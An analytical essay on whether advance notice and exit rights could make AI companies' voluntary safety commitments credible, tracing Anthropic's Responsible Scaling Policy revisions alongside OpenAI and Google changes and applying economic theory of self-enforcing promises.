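# Can Advance Notice and Exit Rights Make Corporate AI Safety Commitments Credible?

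## What AI companies promise about safety, and how they change it

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about how they will keep those models from doing serious harm, and they can mostly rewrite these promises without anyone else's agreement. The oldest policy of this kind belongs to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Since September 2023 the company had promised to pause developing and releasing stronger models if its safeguards were inadequate for them. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, and the version that took effect that month no longer contained this promise.

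Under one proposal, a company could still weaken its safety promises, but it would commit to announcing the change in advance and letting anyone who objected leave easily. If enough customers would leave, the company would lose revenue by weakening its promises, so it would have a reason to keep them even where no court would enforce them.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A *safety commitment* is a single statement in which a company binds itself to a safety practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A company *backslides* when it weakens, drops or ignores a safety commitment for its own advantage. A company that makes the same change to the text because better evidence calls for it is not backsliding.

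*Advance notice* means telling those affected what will change, a stated time before the change takes effect. An *exit right* is the right to end a relationship without penalty if the other side changes its terms. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. This last condition is hard to meet. A company can sincerely promise in 2023 to pause in 2026, then find in 2026 that pausing would mean losing the market to a rival.

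### Where the promises stand

Safety promises turn up in four kinds of document, which differ in whom they bind and in who can change them.

| Document | Whom it binds | Who may rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company, mostly by its own word | The company |
| Usage policy | Mainly the customers, who accept limits on what they do with the model | The company |
| Consumer terms | The company and each individual user, as a contract | Usually the company, under a clause that lets it change the contract alone |
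| Negotiated contract | The company and one business or government customer | Both sides together, unless they agreed otherwise |

A usage policy sets rules for customers, such as a ban on using a model to design weapons, but readers easily mistake it for a promise by the company. It protects the public only as far as the company enforces it, and the company can grant exceptions. Consumer terms are a full contract, but users cannot negotiate them. Lawyers call the clause that lets one side amend them a *unilateral modification clause*. A customer normally has a veto over changes only in a negotiated contract, and only for the promises it asked for.

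AI companies make their most ambitious safety promises in their safety frameworks, which have comparatively little legal backing. Anthropic describes version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and addresses legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. The framework can affect contracts indirectly, because a designated officer must check major deals for consistency with it, but that check is internal to Anthropic. A business customer who wants the right to hold the company to its framework would have to get the promise written into its own agreement. People who are neither the company nor its customers have no such agreement, and much of the damage these policies address would be *third-party harm*, which falls on them.

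### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from if-then promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and upwards) and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place in time. It spelled out the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when announcing version 3.0.

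Anthropic's safety commitment always had an exception. Version 1.0 of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. Readers could easily miss this because the exception was in a footnote, while on the opening page of version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

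Anthropic had already loosened its safety policy through smaller revisions before 2026. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 then extended the interval to six months, with the company saying that the shorter one forced teams to rush. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company built models at the level below. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded a wider group of insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. The reasons it gave for these changes were plausible. For the insider exclusion, it argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a handful of employees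 stealing the model would add little to that risk. Even so, a series of small revisions like these can change a policy considerably.

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. It listed in one column what Anthropic planned to do regardless of what its rivals did, and in another what it thought the whole industry should do. Much of what Anthropic had promised moved into the second column, and it wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The clearest example is security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model, which went from a requirement for future models to a recommendation. The ASL-3 protections already in place remained a firm promise.

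Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that crossing it obliged Anthropic to publish an argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has neither the threshold nor the obligation. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers without explanation. That looks like a *silent change*, a material change that the company's own account of its revision does not identify. (A change is *material* if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows.) Anthropic's version list has marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, where readers would most want one.

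In exchange, Anthropic took on new publishing duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Outside review is required only if a report covers extremely capable models and Anthropic has heavily redacted it.

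Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. It will hold back if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case for its own. So the duty to pause now depends on Anthropic's own judgment of what other companies are doing, and the company concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell.

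Anthropic published four more versions by 8 July 2026, and some changes tightened the policy while others loosened it. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. For reasons of secrecy, version 3.4 guaranteed access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The company also twice rewrote its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it to. Anthropic first added this clarification in April, after readers of version 3.0 asked for clearer language.

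Anthropic has at least published the new documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, Anthropic records that it met one goal in October, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards. The target was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside hackers in Anthropic's reward programme combined, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

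### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses the means to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so a model could approach a threshold without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it. The US government had lost interest in regulation. And the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since the research organisation RAND describes the top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

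Williams and Freund also describe an incentive problem. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinously expensive duty, a company has a strong incentive to find that it has not crossed the threshold, so a strict promise can make the company's account of its own risks less honest.

Much of the anger was about what Anthropic had said in the past. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often in response to his concern that it had already broken vaguer assurances about not pushing AI capabilities forward. Others said people had made career decisions based on the commitment to pause. The critic argued that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything, and that Anthropic should have described the policy as a statement of its present intentions. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic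 to the rewrite, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped to devise such policies in 2023, replied in a personal capacity. He wrote that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. The aims were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that lawmakers could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. The original proposal had included escape clauses in case careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not. He had always expected the first version of such a new kind of policy to change beyond recognition, and he wished it had not looked so much like a unilateral promise. On whether the company could change the policy at will, he said that he had begun pushing for this revision in February 2025 and that it had taken a year of hard work.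 He also asked for specifics about who had promised what to whom, and said he had seen few.

Karnofsky is right that the exception existed, but Anthropic amended its policy instead of using it. The exception applied when a rival was passing a danger threshold without adequate protection, and in version 3.0 the company wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". The power to amend rests with people inside the company. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect. With an escape clause, outsiders at least know what would release the company from its promise, whereas the power to amend has no such conditions.

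Karnofsky also doubted that any leading company would slow down by much because a policy like this required it to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic did announce a pause, though no promise obviously required it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the decision as a pause in general release, a weaker step because a company can keep training and using a model it does not sell. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

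One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that any unilateral pause must be ruinous. It also doesn't make the old promise credible. A company that pauses when it sees fit may have shown good judgement, but outsiders still cannot count on it to pause again. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that the field should slow down. He wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. Nolan reports that Anthropic itself will try 14 days. Version 3.0 has the same gap between what the company recommends for everyone and what it will do alone.

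### Was it backsliding?

The definition depends on motive, but outsiders can see only texts and dates. Here the dates fit two explanations. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to publish the argument about risk. The rewrite removed the threshold two weeks after the announcement.

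Anthropic may have removed the rule because it was about to become burdensome, or because the company found that its method of measurement didn't work and said so. In favor of the second, more charitable explanation, Karnofsky had been urging the rewrite for a year, since long before that model existed, and on the same 10 February Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground. But the company's leaders had also thought it quite likely that they would reach the higher thresholds within two years, so they had reason all along to expect a burdensome duty. The public facts fit both explanations. It is quite possible that both are true, and that the people involved could not say which reason mattered more.

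A change counts against a company if it loosens a rule shortly before the rule would bind or if the company's own summary omits a deletion, and it counts in the company's favour if the company accepts a new burden in return. It also matters whether the stated reason explains the direction of the change. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to redraw a threshold, but they would justify a stricter one, with safeguards coming earlier, just as well as a looser one. The argument about rivals does explain the loosening, but the public can't check how much pressure rivals were exerting. By these criteria, the evidence on version 3.0 is mixed. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but grew more positive, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would make the company more transparent. On balance, they also preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise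 it would not keep. That seems a fair verdict on the document, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the company's next promise.

One advantage of advance notice and exit rights is that nobody has to determine why a company changed its commitment. A customer who dislikes the change can leave, whatever the motive. The drawback is that an honest revision that looks bad will lose the company as many customers as a cynical one.

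### OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

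OpenAI's clause is similar to the exception in Anthropic's version 2.0, but it is stated more prominently and has more conditions. Anyone who has relied on OpenAI's framework since the clause was added has had fair warning that the framework's strength depends partly on the least careful competitor. But OpenAI can also weaken the framework later without breaking a promise, because the promise already allows for it. OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the clause sets no interval between the public acknowledgement and the change.

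In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It replaced the list with more general language about human oversight, international law and human rights. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote at the time that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This argument was geopolitical, and they offered no finding that AI weapons had turned out safer than Google thought in 2018. It is therefore hard to class the change as a revision that better evidence called for, as defined above. The pledge also differed from Anthropic's in whom it protected, since few of the people who might one day face an AI weapon have a Google contract they could cancel.

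### The premises

Advance notice and the freedom to leave can hold a company to its safety promises only if a given change to those promises meets six conditions. If even one condition is not met, the company may no longer be bound by its promises.

1. The company announces the change, early enough for others to respond.
2. The people who hear of it understand what is changing.
3. Enough of them care about it to act.
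4. Those who care can leave at a cost they are willing to bear.
5. Their leaving, or the prospect of it, costs the company more than it gains by weakening the promise.
6. The people who can leave are the ones who would feel the harm, or will act for those who would.

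## How notice and the threat of leaving could hold a company to its word

A promise is *self-enforcing* if the promiser keeps it without a court because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Economists and legal scholars worked out most of the theory while studying bargaining, inflation and shoddy goods, well before anyone wrote a safety framework. Their work explains how a company can make a promise sincerely and still break it, and it leads to a rough formula for how many customers would have to leave to make weakening a promise unprofitable.

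### Why a sincere promise can fail later

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can choose the best available plan, keep the same goals, learn nothing new, and still want to drop the plan later. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and the government would never have to decide whether to keep its word. But people can see that dams will be the better choice once the houses are standing, so they build on the flood plain anyway and the government then builds the dams.

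The mathematics is short. Suppose there are two periods, and people in the first period act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that plans everything at the start counts two effects of its second-period policy: what the policy does when it arrives, and what the expectation of it does beforehand. By the second period the earlier choices are in the past, so a government that decides afresh ignores the effect on them. In symbols, with S for social welfare, x₁ and x₂ for people's choices in the two periods and π₂ for the later policy, the term it drops is

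(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is how much the expected policy changes people's early choices, and the bracket is how much those choices matter to welfare. Unless one of them is zero, the best plan at the start differs from the one the government will want to follow later. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize treats this as a time consistency problem that affects many policy decisions. The two economists stress that the problem doesn't require policymakers to be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted.

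A promise to pause AI development has the same structure. In 2023 it could help a company recruit worried researchers, reassure customers and earn some patience from governments. By 2026 the researchers have taken the jobs, and the company keeps the benefit of their past work even if it changes its mind. But the cost of pausing is still to come. The model shows that a promise can fail even when everyone is honest, so a company's good character is not enough to make its promise credible.

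The houses on the flood plain are built only once, but an AI company has to keep attracting staff and customers. If breaking a promise today makes them harder to attract later, part of the dropped term comes back into the company's calculation.

### Ways of binding oneself

If a promiser's incentives will change, one answer is to offset the change in advance. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956, reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960) gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. By giving up some of his freedom, the buyer has made it true that he won't pay more than $16,000, and the seller can accept that price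 or lose the sale.

The bet works only if the buyer can't get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party and pay them to release the buyer. A company can get out of a safety framework even more easily, since its own board can usually approve that.

Companies can also make a promise credible by staking their reputation on it, which Schelling thought was sometimes the only means available. For this to work, people have to know both what the company promised and what it then did. A silent change misleads readers about the altered clause and also removes the publicity that gave the pledge its force. Loopholes weaken a pledge too, because the other side will discount it from the start if they can see in advance how the company might talk its way out.

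Schelling also noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. Although nobody wants a lawsuit, a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. A company that describes its safety framework as voluntary keeps its freedom but gives up this simple way of being believed. Where courts are unavailable, Schelling thought, many agreements hold only because each side values its future dealings with the other more than what it could gain by cheating now. Cutting a large bargain into small pieces helps. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does will both be tempted to cheat, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever has much at risk. A monthly subscription similarly limits how much a customer risks, at least in fees.

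Customers' threats to leave have to be believable too. Schelling separates threats to do what someone would want to do anyway from threats to do something that would hurt the person making them, which nobody will believe unless that person is somehow bound to carry them out. Threats to leave over a safety commitment could be of either kind. A hospital that chose a supplier for its safety record may want to leave when the supplier lowers its standards. A programmer whose coding assistant works as well as before would lose something by leaving and gain little, and the company knows it. An exit right makes leaving easier, but it doesn't give customers a reason to leave.

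Another device is the hostage, something valuable that one party hands over and stands to lose if it cheats. Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments and involve reciprocal acts by which both sides safeguard the relationship. In the AI market, customers give most of the hostages. A business that builds its software around one company's model makes a specialised investment that it will partly lose if it leaves. That loss is a *switching cost*, a term for the money, time, data and habits that a customer loses or spends by moving to another supplier. The company gives up nothing comparable unless it takes a step such as posting a bond. An exit right can reduce this imbalance by letting the customer recover some of its investment.

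However, hostages are open to the same objection as promises, because they deter only if the holder would keep them if the company broke its word. If customers would forgive the company rather than leave, it has little to fear.

### Customers in place of courts

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of repeat business can make a firm keep its promises without a court to enforce them. In their model, managers care only about money, and buyers cannot judge a product's quality before they pay. A firm can cheat by selling poor goods at the price of good ones. It makes an extra profit once, but then every customer learns of the cheating and none trusts the firm again. The firm will keep its promise only if the present value of the profits it would lose on future sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

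Even perfectly informed customers are not enough to keep a firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price just covers the cost of production, so an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers get reliable quality only if they pay a premium above the recoverable costs of production, because the firm then has income to lose if it cheats. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because people had to trust them with precious metals.

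Customers' threat to leave an AI company is weaker when their departure would barely reduce its profit. A price war would have this effect if it wiped out the profit on selling access to models, even though price competition is normally good for customers. Scarce computing capacity has the same effect, because a company with a queue of buyers can give a departing customer's share of its machines to the next in line.

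Klein and Leffler generously assume that everyone hears about cheating. They acknowledge in a footnote that cheating is more profitable, and the premium has to be higher, if word spreads imperfectly, new customers don't know about the cheating or old ones forget it. In a review of later work on contracts that courts cannot fully enforce, the economist MacLeod found that how well repeat business works depends heavily on the kind of good, and that it is generally not the most efficient arrangement. Better law and payment by performance can often improve on it.

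In *One-Way Contracts* (2010), the legal scholar Ben-Shahar took the idea to its extreme by imagining consumer contracts that bound only the consumer. An airline could collect the full fare, but nobody could sue it for breach of contract if the plane left late or flew to the wrong city. Fraud, injury and crime would remain illegal. Ben-Shahar argues that many consumer contracts already work like this in practice, because most claims are too small to be worth pursuing and companies can word their contracts to avoid consumer protection law.

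In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, he describes what might replace the courts. Customers would insist on paying later, or in small instalments, so that they could stop paying. Phone companies would have to sell service without long commitments. Insurers could cover broken promises and refuse to insure dealings with the worst offenders, while marketplaces could compensate cheated buyers and expel the sellers. New customers would check ratings to see how a firm had treated others. He also claims that consumers might be better off without the right to sue for breach, because the belief that the law protects them slows the growth of these substitutes.

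Ben-Shahar's real-world cases are supermarkets, taxis and restaurants. He searched New York case law and found no successful consumer claim against a taxi company or restaurant for breach of contract, yet people still take taxis and eat out. He acknowledges that the argument is exploratory and that he has not measured how much protection people would gain or lose. He makes an exception for insurance contracts, since a customer whose house has burned down has enough at stake to sue.

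A safety framework is already close to a one-way contract, but the supermarket is a poor model for it. A shopper can see the bruise on an apple, buys more apples the next week and can usually find another shop. A customer of an AI company cannot tell from using a chatbot whether the company has stopped testing whether its models help with biological weapons. If the missing test ever matters, the harm may come years later and to somebody else. A company can therefore weaken its safety commitments while keeping its customers satisfied, and its ratings will reflect only their satisfaction.

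One-sided terms also have a respectable defense. Bebchuk and Posner (2006), in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets*, argue that they can be efficient when courts can't observe everything that matters and the firm worries more about its reputation than the customer does. Such a firm can use its freedom sensibly, whereas a customer with an enforceable right might abuse it. AI companies argue similarly when they ask for room to revise their frameworks as they learn. But the argument depends on reputation working, and Arbel (2020) replies that people too readily assume reputation arises naturally and is reliable, when reviewers' incentives and biases can systematically distort it. Arbel would rather strengthen reputation systems than give up on them. For safety commitments, that would require someone to find out about changes and tell people, since buyers won't discover them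 by using the product.

### Leaving and complaining

Customers who dislike what a company does can leave, or they can stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in a 1970 book. *Voice* means trying to change a company's conduct by complaint, vote or protest while staying with it. Most economists had concentrated on exit and political scientists on voice, and Hirschman asked how each affects the other.

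His most troubling answer was that exit can destroy voice. When quality falls, the first customers to leave are often those who care most about it and would have complained loudest and most usefully. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers could switch to road transport, so the railway lost the people most likely to fight for better service. It could also absorb the lost revenue because the state covered its losses. Investors' money might protect an AI company in the same way for a while, though investors who are paying for growth may react to departures faster than a government would.

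This effect could be strong for safety commitments. Few customers read a revised framework closely enough to object, and the others may rely on them to notice problems. If those few all leave after the first bad revision, the company will hear fewer informed objections to the second. It might even be glad to see them go. Hirschman described comfortable monopolists who welcomed a little competition because it drew away their most troublesome customers.

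He also thought exit works best when a company has both alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the company that something is wrong by leaving, while the inert ones stay and give it the time and money to fix the problem. If every customer left on the day of the announcement, the company might not survive to correct its mistake. Exit does nothing when several firms sell equally poor goods, because each loses its own disappointed customers and picks up the others', so none is under pressure to improve. If all the leading AI companies loosened their frameworks around the same time, a customer who left one in protest could easily end up paying another that had done the same.

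In later reflections, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman noted that he had generally treated exit as no burden except where people felt loyalty, while assuming that voice took time, effort and sometimes money. This had biased the comparison against voice. Leaving an AI provider can be difficult, and some people who cannot easily leave, such as employees with unvested shares, may have considerable power to complain. The possibility of exit can also strengthen a complaint, because a company listens more carefully to a customer who could leave.

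### How many customers would have to leave

These ideas lead to a simple condition. Let M be the yearly profit that a company makes from its customers, and G the extra yearly profit it would make by backsliding. Let x be the share of customers who would leave in response, or more exactly the share of the profit that would leave with them, since one large business may be worth thousands of subscribers. If the gain and the departures are both permanent, backsliding brings in G a year and costs xM a year. The company has no financial reason to backslide if xM is at least as large as G, that is, if

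x ≥ G/M.

In a hypothetical example, a company makes $100 million a year in profit from its customers and would gain $10 million a year by dropping a safety commitment. The threat of leaving would hold the company to that commitment only if customers who account for at least 10% of the profit would leave if the company broke it.

x depends on several of the premises listed earlier. It is the share of customers who learn of the change, times the share of those who care enough to leave, times the share of those who can leave. x is usually much smaller than any of these three shares.

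| Learn of the change | Of those, care enough to leave | Of those, can leave | Share who leave (x) | Yearly loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% | $2.4 million | No |
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 10.8% | $10.8 million | Yes |
| 20% | 30% | 100% | 6% | $6 million | No |
| 100% | 30% | 40% | 12% | $12 million | Yes |

All these figures are invented. With the first set, the company would lose $2.4 million a year and gain $10 million by breaking its promise, so it breaks it. Tripling the share of people who hear of the change and making it easier to leave raises the loss to $10.8 million, which is just enough to deter the company. In this example, telling everyone would also deter it, without any new exit right. An exit right without notice would fail even if leaving cost nothing, because too few people would know about the change.

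That last result is probably too optimistic. The 20% who would have heard anyway are likely to be the most interested customers. Suppose that 30% of them care enough to leave, but only 10% of the remaining 80% do. Then 14% of all customers both know and care. If 40% of those customers can leave, x is 5.6%, and the promise fails even though everyone has heard the news. Additional notices reach people who are less and less likely to act on them.

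How long customers stay away matters as much as how many leave. If the 10.8% who leave in the second case all come back after three months, the company loses $2.7 million once but keeps gaining $10 million a year, so it recovers the loss in a little over three months. A company that expects this can wait for the customers to return.

Customers can deter a single lapse much more easily than a permanent change in the rules, provided that they hear of the lapse and stay away afterwards. Suppose the company saves $10 million once by skipping an expensive round of tests, and the customers who leave because of it never return. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent loss of half a million dollars a year has a present value of $10 million, so losing 0.5% of customers would be enough to cancel the saving.

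The company can also divide a big change into small ones. If it drops the commitment in four steps, each worth $2.5 million a year, then 2.5% of customers would have to leave at each step to deter it. A minor edit might drive away only 1%, in which case four edits would lose the company about $4 million a year and gain it $10 million. Schelling saw this weakness in threats that can only be carried out all at once, and he proposed attaching a small penalty to each small step. A business that pays for model access by the unit can impose such a penalty by moving a tenth of its work to a rival after each edit, but an individual subscriber can mostly only stay or cancel.

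The figures also illustrate Hirschman's point about demanding customers. In the failing case, 6% of customers know of the change and care enough to leave. The 2.4% who can leave do so, and the other 3.6% cannot. When the company next weakens a commitment, it will already have lost most of the customers willing and able to punish it by leaving. Unless new customers come to care, the second change will cost the company less than the first.

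The condition leaves out a good deal. Looser rules may attract some customers, so x should count departures net of arrivals. Staff may resign, regulators may take an interest, and investors may object, any of which could change the company's decision even if no customer cancels. Nobody outside the company knows M or G very precisely, and the company can only guess at x before it acts. A cautious board might keep a promise at an expected x of 6% because it fears x could reach 15%, while a confident one might break it at an expected 12%. The formula is still useful because it shows that a reform must change G, M or at least one of the three shares to make the promise more credible.

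### What notice adds

Advance notice affects several of these quantities at once, so it should be considered separately from the right to leave. Most obviously, it raises the share of customers who learn of the change, though by how much depends on how many of them read the notice.

Notice also gives customers time to prepare. A business that learns of a change on the day it takes effect may need months to test another model and rewrite its software, and by then it may have got used to the new rules. With 90 days' warning, it can do some of this work beforehand, so more customers who want to leave can do so. Notice also partly offsets the way exit weakens voice, because critics are still customers during those 90 days and can object while they have business to withdraw. The company can then back down before it has either made the change or lost them.

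A notice period also gives customers time to act together. A single customer who leaves gives up a useful service and changes nothing, so even people who care a great deal may stay. They might leave if they knew that enough others would, and they could use the notice period to find out, for instance by collecting pledges that take effect only once 10% of customers have signed. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast studied a medieval version of this problem, in which a ruler could do without the trade of one mistreated foreign merchant but not the trade of them all. Merchant guilds made a joint boycott possible. According to notes on their work at adambrown.info, the model predicts that rulers would encourage guilds because they valued being believed. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which fits this explanation better than the rival view that guilds were simply cartels. By the same reasoning, an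 AI company that badly wanted customers to believe its safety promises might help them organise against it.

Finally, notice delays whatever a company would gain by changing its commitment. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott similarly proposed that Congress set rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. A government can't exploit today's situation with a rule that won't apply until the situation has passed. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that any departure would be obvious.

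Delaying a change costs the company only a modest amount if the gain is lasting. In the invented example, waiting 90 days for the extra $10 million a year costs about $2.5 million, once. If that were the only obstacle, the company would announce the change and wait. But some gains depend on speed. Suppose the company earns the extra profit only if it releases a model before a rival does, which requires launching within 60 days. A 90-day notice period would then eliminate the whole gain, even if no customers left.

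This is also when the company has most reason to skip the notice. Keeping its promise to announce the change would cost it $10 million a year, whereas an unannounced change would lose it only the customers who find out some other way and leave. If 20% find out, half of them would have to leave to make the company regret it. The missing notice might anger them more than the change, and it is easier to prove, since anyone can check whether an announcement came 90 days beforehand. But skipping the notice also leaves most of the customers who might have punished the company for it without a warning. The promise to give notice therefore needs some support beyond the customer departures that notice is meant to trigger.

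## What counts as advance notice

Customers can punish a company for skipping a notice only if they can tell that it skipped one. A company could technically keep a promise of advance notice while giving people almost no warning, for example by publishing a new safety framework five minutes before it begins acting on it.

How useful a notice is depends on five features:

1. *Lead time*: how long before the change the company announces it.
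2. *Content*: whether people receive the old wording, the new wording and the reason, or only the news that something has changed.
3. *Channel*: whether the company sends the notice to people or leaves them to find it.
4. *Audience*: whether it tells only its customers, or also its staff, regulators and the public.
5. *Entrenchment*: whether the company can change the notice rule itself without notice. To entrench a rule is to make it harder to change than ordinary rules.

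The notice period should be long enough for people to act on the notice. A researcher can probably compare two versions of a policy and publish an objection within a week or two, while a business that wants to change suppliers may need months. Entrenchment supports the other four features, since a company that can cut its notice period from ninety days to zero overnight hasn't really promised ninety days.

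Anthropic has given reasonable notice of changes to its rules for customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), dated 8 October, summarises the new rules and links to the full text. The rules took effect on 12 November, so customers had five weeks to read them and either adapt or leave. Anthropic has given less notice of changes to the policy that restricts its own conduct.

### Five hard cases

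Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped its earlier promise to pause, on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. The company explained its reasons, but outsiders had no chance to object while the old policy still applied. Same-day publication lets people judge a change and leave because of it, but it doesn't count as advance notice because it leaves no period before the change takes effect when the company could still back down.

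Some consumer terms require even less of the company. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms and privacy policies of six AI companion apps, including one built on xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok's terms let the company notify its global users by changing the "Effective Date" at the top of the page, with no duty to email anyone. Two of the Chinese apps, Xingye and Zhumengdao, promise to tell users about major changes, and such notices tend to appear as banners or messages in the app. Grok was the only one of the six with a public archive of its earlier terms, so a researcher could reconstruct its changes more easily than those of the other five, but an ordinary user would have to keep checking the page.

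An explanation published weeks after a change is also useful. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic discussed changes to its safety framework since the previous report, including a new threshold for biological and chemical weapons that had applied since 26 May. A considered explanation may well be better than a hurried one, and it helps people decide whether to trust the company next time, but it can't help a customer who would have wanted to leave before the change.

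Emergencies are more difficult, because sometimes a company should act at once. If it discovers that people are getting around its safeguards, for example, it should not have to wait thirty days to tighten them. A rule could require notice only when a company loosens a commitment, but people can disagree about which changes do that. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research so that a model does not cross it if AI tools merely keep overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents this as a better expression of what the threshold was for, but someone who had read the old wording differently could fairly call it a loosening.

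It seems safer to require notice of every material change, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The company would publish the conditions for the exception in advance, so people would know when it could make a change without notice. When those conditions arose, the company could act immediately and would publish the change that day. The change would lapse after perhaps thirty days unless it had gone through the ordinary procedure by then.

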